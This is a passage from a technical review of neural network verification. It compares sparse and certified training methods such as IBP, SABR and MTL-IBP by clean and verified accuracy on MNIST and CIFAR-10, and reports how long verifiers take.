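| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 43.9 / 31.3 | 44.6 / 31.2 | 43.0 / 30.9 | 40.9 / 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 46.4 / 31.4 | 43.7 / 30.7 | 42.0 / 29.9 | 39.7 / 28.6 |

At 90% sparsity, verified accuracy falls only slightly. At 99%, verified error rises by 5.1 points for the four-layer MNIST network and 3.4 for the MNIST ResNet, although Kaur and Salekin state that it stays within 3% of the dense network's throughout. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by up to 6.7 points. At 99.9% sparsity, the seven-layer networks lose about ten points of verified accuracy.

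Kaur and Salekin also applied steps 2 to 4 to a pruned dense network, which sometimes worked better than starting from a random sparse one. On MNIST, all three networks beat SparseVLR in both clean and verified accuracy, but at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, all three collapsed to 10% accuracy. The collapse seems to come from the inherited weights, which are so large that newly grown weights rarely survive the next round of pruning. Giving the surviving connections of the four-layer network new random values restored its verified accuracy to 25.0%, close to SparseVLR's result.

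These experiments show that certified networks can be very sparse, but they don't establish that sparsity makes verification faster. Kaur and Salekin measured verified accuracy only with interval arithmetic, which involves no search.

### Choosing a method

Certified training is usually the better choice for someone who needs proofs. The table gives clean accuracy / verified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. Xiao and colleagues trained their networks adversarially with an ℓ1 penalty, a weight cutoff and ReLU pruning. The other rows are from CTBench.

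| Training | Network | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Small | 64.6 / 45.5 | 50.7 / 7.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, with RS loss | Small | 61.1 / 45.9 | 40.5 / 20.3 |
| PGD with an ℓ1 penalty | CNN7 | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 |
| IBP | CNN7 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | CNN7 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 |

The PGD row shows that an ℓ1 penalty does not make a large adversarially trained network verifiable. At 2/255, the penalty's coefficient was twice the one Xiao and colleagues used, yet the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust when given 1,000 seconds for each. Ten images is a small sample, and the verifier would prove none of them robust about 6% of the time even for a network with 25% verified accuracy. However, the result was the same in all five benchmark settings.

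The small networks and CNN7 differ in size, and the studies used different verifiers, so the table cannot separate the effect of the training loss from these other differences. Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of two MNIST networks with the same design also favoured certified training.

Certified training lowers clean accuracy. On CNN7, clean accuracy is about 10 points lower with MTL-IBP than with PGD training at 2/255, and about 24 points lower at 8/255. Accuracy under attack is also lower at 2/255 (67.7% with MTL-IBP and 72.4% with PGD), but is about 36% for both at 8/255. Adversarial training is therefore preferable when good performance against known attacks is enough, and an ℓ1 penalty can then help to compress the network. Adversarial training is also an option when the network is small enough for a complete verifier to handle.

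Better tuning can reduce the drop in accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% verified accuracy with SABR at 2/255. They tuned on the test images, as is common in this field, and found that tuning on separate validation images gave worse results.

The choice of certified training method depends on the verifier. Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255 with verifiers of increasing strength. MN-BaB is a complete branch-and-bound verifier.

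| Training | Proved by intervals | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

Pure interval training is the clear choice when only interval arithmetic is available for verification. SABR and MTL-IBP are better with a complete verifier and enough computing time. For the networks Kaulen and colleagues selected at 2/255, α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image on those trained with MTL-IBP and 7 seconds on those trained with interval training. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 hours to 208 and barely changed which settings performed best. A short limit is therefore enough for comparing ℓ1 coefficients, starting with zero and 10⁻⁶, before a final run with the full limit.
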